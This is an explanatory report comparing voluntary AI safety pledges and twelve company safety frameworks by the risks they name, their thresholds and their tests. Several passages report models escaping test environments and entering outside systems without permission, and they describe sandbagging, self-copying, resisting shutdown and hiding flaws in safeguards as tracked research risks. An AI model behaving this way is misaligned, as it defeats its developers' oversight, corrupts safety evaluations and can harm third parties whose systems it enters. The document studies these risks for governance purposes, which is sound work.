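# Which AI Safety Risks Voluntary Industry Commitments Cover and Which They Neglect

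## What is a voluntary safety commitment, and when does it cover a risk?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company makes when no law requires it. In AI, these promises come mainly from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023, their developers have promised, individually and jointly, to test the models for certain dangers, protect them from theft, and restrict or withhold any that prove too dangerous. The dangers range from a user seeking help with a biological weapon to a model escaping its operators' control.

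The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI risk management as largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal duties. The definition includes the words "when it made the promise" because a company may have volunteered in 2023 to do something that a statute later required. Where no statute requires the practice, the company can still change its promise, and sometimes the promise itself allows for this.

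### Four kinds of instrument

A joint pledge is a single text that several companies sign. The standard example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Amazon, OpenAI, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu of China, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). All signatories have to accept the same words, so a joint pledge tends to leave out issues on which they disagree. In 2023, for example, Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of its competitors did not. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the pledge both sides signed that year contained no guidance on how a company should decide whether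 to release a model in that way.

A safety framework is a company's own policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The number grew partly because each signatory of the Seoul pledge agreed to publish one. Some of the documents they published in response don't qualify. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices among the published policies.

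Some voluntary codes help companies comply with a law. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act requires them to meet the duties it covers either way. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that declines to sign gives up a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act.

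Finally, there are single-issue pledges. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to work against deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. Such a pledge can be quite specific about its subject but doesn't address any others. These pledges also make gaps harder to identify, because a risk missing from a company's safety framework may appear in a pledge the company signed elsewhere.

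### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the first of these commitments on 21 July 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have their models red-teamed, meaning that testers would try to provoke harmful behaviour, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities. They also promised to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market, so they did not cover other models, even those that posed a listed risk. More companies joined in September.

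That same month Anthropic published the first company framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 then made this the expected type of document. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which signatories promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to check whether their models have breached them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they cannot reduce. They say their approaches may change and promise to explain any change publicly. Chinese industry has moved in a similar direction, with 17 companies making their own pledges in December 2024 and updating them in 2025.

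The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
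- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to which the team and the auditor report

The Accord creates no legal duty, and its signatories only suggest that it may make sense to write the steps into law over time. There is also no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards. On 3 December they agreed on some dates with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have its internal team and external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have its board committee meet by 31 January.

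These texts have not become steadily stricter. The Accord goes further than Seoul on the role of the board and on outside audit, which the Seoul signatories promised to use only "as appropriate". But none of its four layers contains a threshold or a condition for releasing a model, both of which were central to the Seoul text.

### How an if-then rule works

A safety framework works through conditional rules, or if-then commitments. If a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company must put a named safeguard in place before releasing the model. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, illustrate the rule with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use such weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

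Several decisions lie behind that sentence. The company first has to work out how the harm could come about. Suppose that a person with no laboratory training wants to grow a pathogen and keeps getting stuck at points where an expert would know what had gone wrong. The company then sets a threshold by describing, in advance, how much help from a model would make a real difference to that person. Before release, it tests the model against that threshold, perhaps with questions written by specialists or a trial in which novices attempt related but harmless tasks with and without the model. If the model falls well short, the company releases it with the ordinary safeguards. The company has committed to stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold, and many frameworks then call for a second assessment, of the risk that remains once those safeguards are working.

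The condition that triggers a commitment is seldom clear-cut. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out, though they had not proved, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A commitment that applies when a company cannot rule out a capability covers considerably more than one that applies only after the capability has been demonstrated, and two frameworks with the same threshold may differ on this point.

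The "then" part of these if-then rules varies more. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared at the end of 2025, OpenAI required security controls and safeguards for a model at its "High" level, and at "Critical" it required further development to halt until the safeguards met a higher standard. Meta's policy was not to release a model at its high level. At Nvidia, a higher risk score mainly meant more paperwork and approval from someone more senior, up to an independent committee. That approval is not itself a safeguard, although the committee may insist on one.

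### Four steps of coverage

Whether a commitment "covers" a risk is therefore a matter of degree. It helps to break the question into four steps:

1. The text names the risk.
2. The text gives a threshold: a level of capability, or of risk, that calls for stronger protection.
3. The company promises to test its models for the risk.
4. The company promises a stated safeguard for any model that reaches the threshold.

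The CBRN rule above takes all four steps, but the Seoul signatories' promise on "societal risks" stops at the first. The phrase occurs once, in a list of good practices, where the companies undertake to prioritise research on the societal risks of frontier models. They set no threshold for these risks and promise no tests or safeguards. A company could keep this promise by funding a research team and still release any model it liked, whatever the team found. For "severe risks", the same companies promise thresholds, assessments, mitigations and, as a last resort, no release. Simply counting the risks that the document mentions would miss this difference.

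The steps need not come in order. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies took steps one and three by naming cyber and biological risks and promising to red-team for them. They set no threshold, and Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. The Seoul text, by contrast, sets out a procedure for severe risks, including thresholds and consequences, but leaves each company to decide which risks those are. Its coverage of any particular danger, such as a biological weapon, therefore depends on what the company writes in its own framework.

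The second of the four steps is the hardest to judge from the outside. Bengio and colleagues found in their 2025 update that many frameworks do not explicitly link a capability to the real-world harm it could cause. The threshold is often implicit in the company's response, such as a delayed release or restricted access, so outsiders learn where it was only afterward. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and an implicit threshold hardly meets that standard.

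### Sorting the risks

Most of the risks at issue fall into three groups, which differ mainly in where the harm starts. Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with an AI system, such as fraud, a cyberattack or an attack with a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it acts against or outside anyone's instructions. Society-wide effects, such as lost jobs, power concentrated in a few hands and information that people can no longer trust, build up across many users and firms. They may arise even when every user is honest and every model works as designed.

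The same event can fall into different groups depending on that starting point. A break-in to a hospital's network is misuse if a criminal uses a model to carry it out, and loss of control if a model does it unprompted while working on another task. The Accord of 2026 has a clause for each. Its signatories promise to monitor their models' capabilities in areas like cybersecurity, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Manipulation also spans two groups. A covert influence campaign is misuse, but it may contribute to a slow decline in people's ability to judge what they read, which is a society-wide effect.

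Published classifications group AI risks slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues (in the 2026 report) divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control and everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, which doesn't fit any of the three groups above very well. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and human autonomy. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor because it concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers compiled from many earlier classifications, is broader. One of its seven domains covers malicious actors, and another covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, including loss of control. Society-wide effects are spread across several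 of the others, including misinformation, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The choice of classification therefore affects which risks count as neglected. A company that ignores discrimination has a gap when judged against the MIT list but not against the 2026 report.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings in this field. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, which is close to what "society-wide effects" means here. In the EU's AI Act, it is a legal term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm from weapons and cyberattacks. A terrorist's use of a model to build a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classes it as malicious use. A company that reports on its "systemic risks"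 under the EU Code may have tested its model thoroughly for help with weapons and cyberattacks but done nothing about its effects on jobs.

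## Which risks do the commitments name?

Nearly every company framework names help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks as dangers. About half cover AI that does AI research, slightly fewer cover a model escaping its developer's control, and until 2026 hardly any covered manipulation. The joint pledges vary more. One names no particular danger, and another is mostly about measuring how people use AI.

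### Four joint pledges

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered a wider range of risks than any joint pledge since. The seven companies promised to red-team for cyber and biological dangers and to prioritize research on AI's risks to society, naming harmful bias and threats to privacy among them. The pledge therefore covered a model that ranked job applicants unfairly, though the companies promised only to research such problems.

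Ten months later, the Seoul signatories kept the research promise but dropped the examples. The copy of the text in AGORA refers to "severe risks" without naming any weapon or type of attack. A few of its good practices point to particular dangers. For example, the companies promise to guard unreleased model weights against outsiders and insiders, and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, which suggests a concern about deception. Otherwise, each company decides which risks to name. It must give the public specific examples of situations in which its models would pose an intolerable risk, and its thresholds should fit the international agreements that its home government has joined. Most governments have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, but no such treaty exists to guide thresholds for models that resist being shut down.

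The companies that made commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 promised something quite different. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. They made two promises:

- to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland is to host in Geneva in 2027
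- to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages, cultures and local settings

Of the four pledges, the one on usage comes closest to addressing AI's effect on work. India's technology ministry said the pledge was meant to provide evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The companies are well placed to supply some of that evidence, since they can see which tasks people bring to their models. But usage data can't show on their own whether someone lost a job as a result, and measuring how people use a model is different from testing it for a danger. The companies also made no promise to act on what they find. Of the four steps of coverage, the pledge takes only the step of naming the subject.

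The language promise could improve safety, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in a language that its developer tested less. The ministry, though, presents the aim as better performance for diverse populations, and companies can choose their own tools and methods.

In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Nolan reported differing opinions of the New Delhi text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules on AI, thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these had reached the official outcome. He was right that the two promises covered none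 of these risks. However, the Seoul commitments were still in place, and most of the large companies that signed in New Delhi had signed those too.

The Accord of September 2026 also addresses severe risks, and this time the signatories name some. They promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal. The word "like" makes the three areas examples, so an auditor could reasonably ask about others. But the Accord doesn't mention nuclear weapons, manipulation, AI that does AI research, or jobs.

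It does contain the promise, quoted earlier, that models will not break into technical systems in unintended ways. The Seoul and New Delhi texts contain nothing similar. Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, connects the wording to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

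Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all four pledges. Each has therefore promised something on weapons, cyberattacks, bias, the use of AI at work and models that break into computers, although on bias and work they promised only to study the issues. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first three pledges but not the Accord, which has six signatories. xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord, but The Asia Group does not name them among the New Delhi companies.

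### Twelve company frameworks

The frameworks are much more specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and lists the threat models in each. A threat model is a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe, such as a novice using the model's advice to make a pathogen. The table below sorts METR's list into seven columns. "Yes" means only that the framework names the risk, and "2026" marks an entry from a newer document.

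| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Autonomy, misalignment or loss of control | Manipulation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Under study | Yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes (2026) | Yes (2026) | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
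| Meta | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Large-scale scams |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (widened 2026) | Yes (2026) | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Magic | Biological only | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Naver | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| G42 | Biological only | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | Malware | – | – | – | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
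| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Discrimination |

Apart from the OpenAI and Microsoft entries marked 2026, the table shows the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The Anthropic row is best read as a record of what the company had promised before it rewrote its policy, because METR compared version 2.2 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Anthropic now builds the policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports, and has moved its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix.

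### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's row has changed most. At the end of 2025 its Preparedness Framework had three "tracked" categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five more subjects sat in a lower tier of "research categories", which OpenAI thought important but did not yet tie to thresholds. One was nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four all concerned models acting on their own or evading checks:

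- carrying out a long harmful task, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it
- deliberately behaving differently in a test from how the model behaves in real use, known as sandbagging
- copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it, for example by hiding flaws in their code

Manipulation was in neither tier. In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations in California and the European Union. Because OpenAI wrote the new entries to meet regulatory duties, they are weaker evidence of what it would promise voluntarily.

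The Preparedness Framework may soon change as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

Microsoft revised its existing framework rather than adding a second one. METR's comparison listed three threat models for the earlier version: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", which included automating AI research. The appendix of thresholds in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) also has headings for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

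These additions bring both companies into line with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires every signatory to its safety provisions to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's new tiers cover exactly those four. In December 2025, Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies whose framework named all four. Anthropic and Amazon had also signed the Code, but neither company's framework mentioned manipulation then, though a company can address the Code's requirements in a separate document, as OpenAI has done.

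### What is common and what is rare

All of the twelve companies except Cohere name biological weapons, most of them together with chemical ones. All except Naver name cyberattacks in some form. Naver's framework covers misuse in general, with biochemical weapons as an example. Two of the eleven companies counted for cyberattacks are weak cases, because Cohere mentions only malware and Anthropic listed cyber operations as a danger that needed more investigation before it could set a threshold.

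Nuclear and radiological weapons appear less often, in six frameworks at the end of 2025. They are usually included through the standard phrase "CBRN", so a "Yes" in that column may reflect the phrase more than any separate work on these weapons. Amazon's threshold, for instance, is a single sentence about whether a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. OpenAI had treated the four weapon types separately and left nuclear and radiological threats among its research categories, so its framework looked narrower than Amazon's on this point but was more informative.

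Automated AI research also appears in six commitments. The concern is that it could make other risks arrive sooner. Amazon says a model that can do this research could hasten the development of other models with dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and METR adds that abilities could spread or grow faster than people's capacity to oversee them. Meta does not list automated research as a risk, but it accepts that such research might strengthen a model's other abilities and takes this into account when it tests for them.

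Five companies had entries on autonomy, misalignment or loss of control in December 2025. Only Google DeepMind used the word misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it called its approach exploratory. The other four entries had little in common. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, asked whether a model could keep itself running and copy itself if it was given its own weights and told to do so. Microsoft asked whether a model could complete several days' worth of human work alone. The xAI framework used tests of honesty and flattery, and Naver named loss of control as one of its two broad risk categories. A company could satisfy any one of these entries without having a plan for the risk described in another.

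Manipulation was the least common of the main risks, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed it. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added it, bringing the total to four. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and then removed it. None of the twelve frameworks lists job loss, concentrated power or the decline of reliable information.

### The two that list discrimination

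Only Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks mention discrimination, and only Cohere's mentions child sexual exploitation. METR says this is because both companies concentrate on risks in particular areas of use rather than only on catastrophes. Cohere sells its models mainly to other businesses. A client that uses a Cohere model to screen loan applications has more reason to worry about illegal discrimination or insecure code than about a pandemic.

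This choice means that Cohere's framework leaves out biological weapons, the risk that all the others include. Nvidia combines the two approaches and lists unlawful discrimination "at-scale" beside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and manipulation. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver or Nvidia. Nvidia therefore covers manipulation and discrimination less firmly than Google DeepMind covers cyberattacks. In December 2025, no company had a capability threshold for discrimination, and the only one for manipulation was Google DeepMind's, which the company labelled exploratory.

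### Same entry, different promise

Two companies with thresholds for the same risk may have promised to act at very different points. Most of the biological thresholds depend on whom the model helps. Anthropic's version 2.2 referred to a person with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, refers to someone with only introductory biology. Meta describes three outcomes, ranging from small groups of modestly skilled people making known weapons to a group with extensive resources developing a new agent. Microsoft's scale starts lower than most, rating a model "medium" if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat and "high" if it gives a meaningful boost to someone with a general scientific education.

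The thresholds also differ in what they compare a model with. A model's help counts only if the person could not have got it elsewhere, so every threshold needs a point of comparison. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Amazon compares it with other public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Suppose three rival chatbots already give a piece of dangerous advice. If those chatbots count as existing tools, a new model that gives the same advice adds nothing by Amazon's measure but a great deal by OpenAI's. Amazon's threshold could therefore rise as the industry advances, even if its wording stays the same.

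xAI measures something else. It worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on a set of restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and its condition for releasing a model is that the model answers fewer than one in 20 of them. A model with an expert's knowledge of pathogens would pass if it reliably refused to share it. The test is a check on the safeguard, whereas most other companies ask what the model could do with no safeguard in place. Both are worth knowing. But xAI's number cannot tell an outsider how much damage would follow if someone found a way around the refusals or stole the weights.

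The cyber entries are at least as varied. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost to a malicious expert of discovering an unknown software flaw or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta includes scams that a model runs from the first friendly message to the transfer of money, for much less than criminals now charge for the service. No other framework in METR's comparison describes a similar scenario, although scams reach far more people than attacks on power grids do. Independent tests had put xAI's models below the level of a human professional, and the company relied on its basic refusal policy while it developed something more specific.

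The companies' thresholds for automated research differ mainly in timing. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's "High" level is a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant. Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably have had their stronger safeguards in place for a while by then. One of Google DeepMind's two levels depends on AI progress having already become substantially faster than in the past, so the evidence for it arrives only after the acceleration has begun.

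### Companies without a framework

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by late 2025, the original sixteen and four that joined later. All of them had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR counts twelve that have done so. IBM and Samsung published documents that METR does not count, as mentioned earlier. That leaves six, which appear without a framework in METR's undated list of published policies:

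- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, from China
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

The same METR list still includes Nvidia among the companies without a published framework, although METR's December 2025 comparison covers Nvidia's framework. Some of the six may also have published one since METR drew up the list.

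None of the twelve frameworks comes from a company based in China or the European Union, which weakens any claim that "the industry" agrees that biological weapons and cyberattacks are the main risks. The agreement is mostly among American companies. The others are one company each from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, plus Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

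The major Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI were not among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul text and have not signed it since. The Chinese industry has its own safety commitments, however. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie Endowment article cited by METR, discusses how closely they mirror the Seoul ones. Like the Seoul text, a joint pledge modelled on it leaves each company to say which risks it treats as severe.

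### What a list of named risks leaves out

A "Yes" in the table is only the first of the four steps of coverage, and METR's figures give some idea of how many frameworks go further. Of the twelve frameworks, nine set capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will test its models. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during a test. Without that effort, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless. All twelve describe some safeguards for models in use. Nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development.

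These figures describe whole documents, but a company may be thorough about one risk and vague about another. For example, Google DeepMind has established thresholds for cyberattacks but offers its misalignment levels only as illustrations.

The table can also make a company look less careful than it is. The eleven blanks for child sexual exploitation do not mean that eleven companies ignore it, because safety frameworks deal with severe harm from the most capable models and companies handle many other harms elsewhere. Their usage policies, which customers accept, forbid things such as sexual images of children however capable the model is, so a capability threshold would add little. Some companies have also signed separate pledges on abuse and on elections.

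Model reports, which companies publish when they release a model, can also cover risks for which a company has set no threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had not yet set a threshold for cyberattacks, but it promised to test its models for the relevant skills, before or after release, and to document any notable results alongside its reports on what the models can do.

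## How do companies decide which risks to include?

Nearly every framework lists biological weapons as a risk, but none lists job loss. OpenAI chooses risks using five tests in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a risk must pass all five before the company promises thresholds and safeguards for it. The tests explain most of OpenAI's list, but they explain less well why it dropped persuasion in 2025. Manipulation returned a year later in a document written to satisfy new laws.

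### The five tests

OpenAI sorts risks by the model ability behind them, such as skill in biology or in hacking. It tracks an ability closely if the risk it creates is:

- plausible: someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the ability whose results closely follow the potential for that harm
- severe: at least one believable scenario ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it
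- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those people, using tools like those of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that closed a chain of hospitals for a week and killed a dozen patients would fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI says it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

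A risk must pass every test, so a very high score on one cannot make up for failing another. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological threats from its list of tracked risks, although few harms could be more severe. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so no one can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a bomb also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI does not say which tests these threats failed, but the secrecy bears on whether the risk is measurable, and the need for materials and equipment bears on whether a model's help would be enough to make the risk plausible.

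OpenAI decides which risks pass the tests through what it describes as a holistic assessment. This draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and the US government, but nobody outside the company has a vote. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models and recommends changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group, although the board may reverse a decision.

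In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing its tests for which risks to include, but the two companies' lists differ. Meta includes large-scale scams, which OpenAI does not track, and leaves out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does. Cohere starts from what can go wrong when businesses use its models, so a model's autonomy has no natural place on its list. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside its existing critical ones. Severity is therefore a matter of degree in its framework, whereas OpenAI uses a single threshold.

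### What a risk gains by passing

An ability that passes all five tests becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI measures it in every release that the framework covers and sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

OpenAI can make an ability a Research Category if it doesn't meet the criteria for a tracked risk but might still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these abilities, improve how it measures them and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It says some abilities belong here because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk, even though they cause no direct harm.

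If OpenAI finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, its framework does not allow OpenAI to release the model until the safeguards are good enough. If OpenAI finds instead that the model can copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, the framework suggests making that subject a Tracked Category, and OpenAI would still have to write the thresholds. Some research subjects affect a release more directly. For example, a model that reaches High in a tracked area and can also work for long periods without direction would need a report on safeguards against misalignment.

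### Five risks put through the tests

The table lists five commonly raised risks. The middle column gives OpenAI's published position, and the last column gives an inference from the wording of the tests.

| Risk | OpenAI's position in April 2025 | Test most likely to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon with a model's help | Tracked | None |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | None, although the harm is indirect |
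| A covert influence campaign | Outside the framework | Severe |
| A model underperforms on purpose in an evaluation | Research | Severe, with measurable a close second |
| Gradual job loss | Not mentioned | Instantaneous or irremediable |

Biological weapons easily meet OpenAI's criteria for including a risk. A model could help a novice get past the steps where they would otherwise be stuck, and OpenAI tests for that help at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. An attack could kill thousands. To determine whether the danger is new, OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. The harm is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release.

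Self-improvement is a less obvious case because faster AI research does not injure anyone by itself. The severe harm comes later, if new abilities arrive faster than people can find and manage their dangers. OpenAI calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, because AI research could speed up in ways that are hard to follow. The risk can also be measured. For example, one sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

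Like self-improvement, sandbagging (underperforming in an evaluation) causes harm only indirectly. A model that hides its knowledge of pathogens during a test hurts no one unless somebody later draws that knowledge out. Yet OpenAI tracks self-improvement and leaves sandbagging in the research tier. A better explanation than indirectness may be that sandbagging is harder to measure. A company can time how long its own research takes, but a model that hides its abilities makes the tests meant to detect them unreliable. OpenAI proposes finding a test that overcomes the concealment, or else assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

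In the influence campaign example, a small group uses a model to run thousands of false accounts before an election. The causal path is clear enough. The outcome is arguably new, because governments could run such campaigns in 2021 but a handful of people on a small budget could not. An election is also hard to undo. However, OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election would qualify only through its consequences, such as violence or an economic crisis, and that link is difficult to show in advance. The risk is also hard to measure, since an experiment on whether a model changes volunteers' minds is weak evidence of its effect on a whole electorate.

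Job loss can pass OpenAI's severity test if lost wages count as economic damage. If five million workers each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total would be $250 billion, which is within OpenAI's range. The obstacle is the final test, because job losses build up over years and governments have imperfect remedies such as retraining and unemployment benefit. OpenAI would therefore have grounds for leaving job loss out however low it set the severity threshold.

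### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI once considered persuasion dangerous enough to track. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its framework for catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models, included persuasion as a category. A model would reach the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, said the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its description of how models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. According to the framework, persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which require severe harm. The framework adds that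 OpenAI already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views and was continuing to study how persuasive its models were. OpenAI also thought many of the problems called for society-wide solutions, and cited its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

Only this last reason applies the five tests, and OpenAI did not say which of them persuasion failed. Its reference to its definition of severe harm suggests that persuasion failed the severity test.

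Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This goes slightly further than OpenAI's text, which still treats influence operations as misuse to detect and disrupt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected in more detail. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that OpenAI must still do its part, and he pointed to the old Critical threshold. He also put OpenAI's argument to o3, an OpenAI model. Its response described the argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's assessment of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but the recommendation is reasonable.

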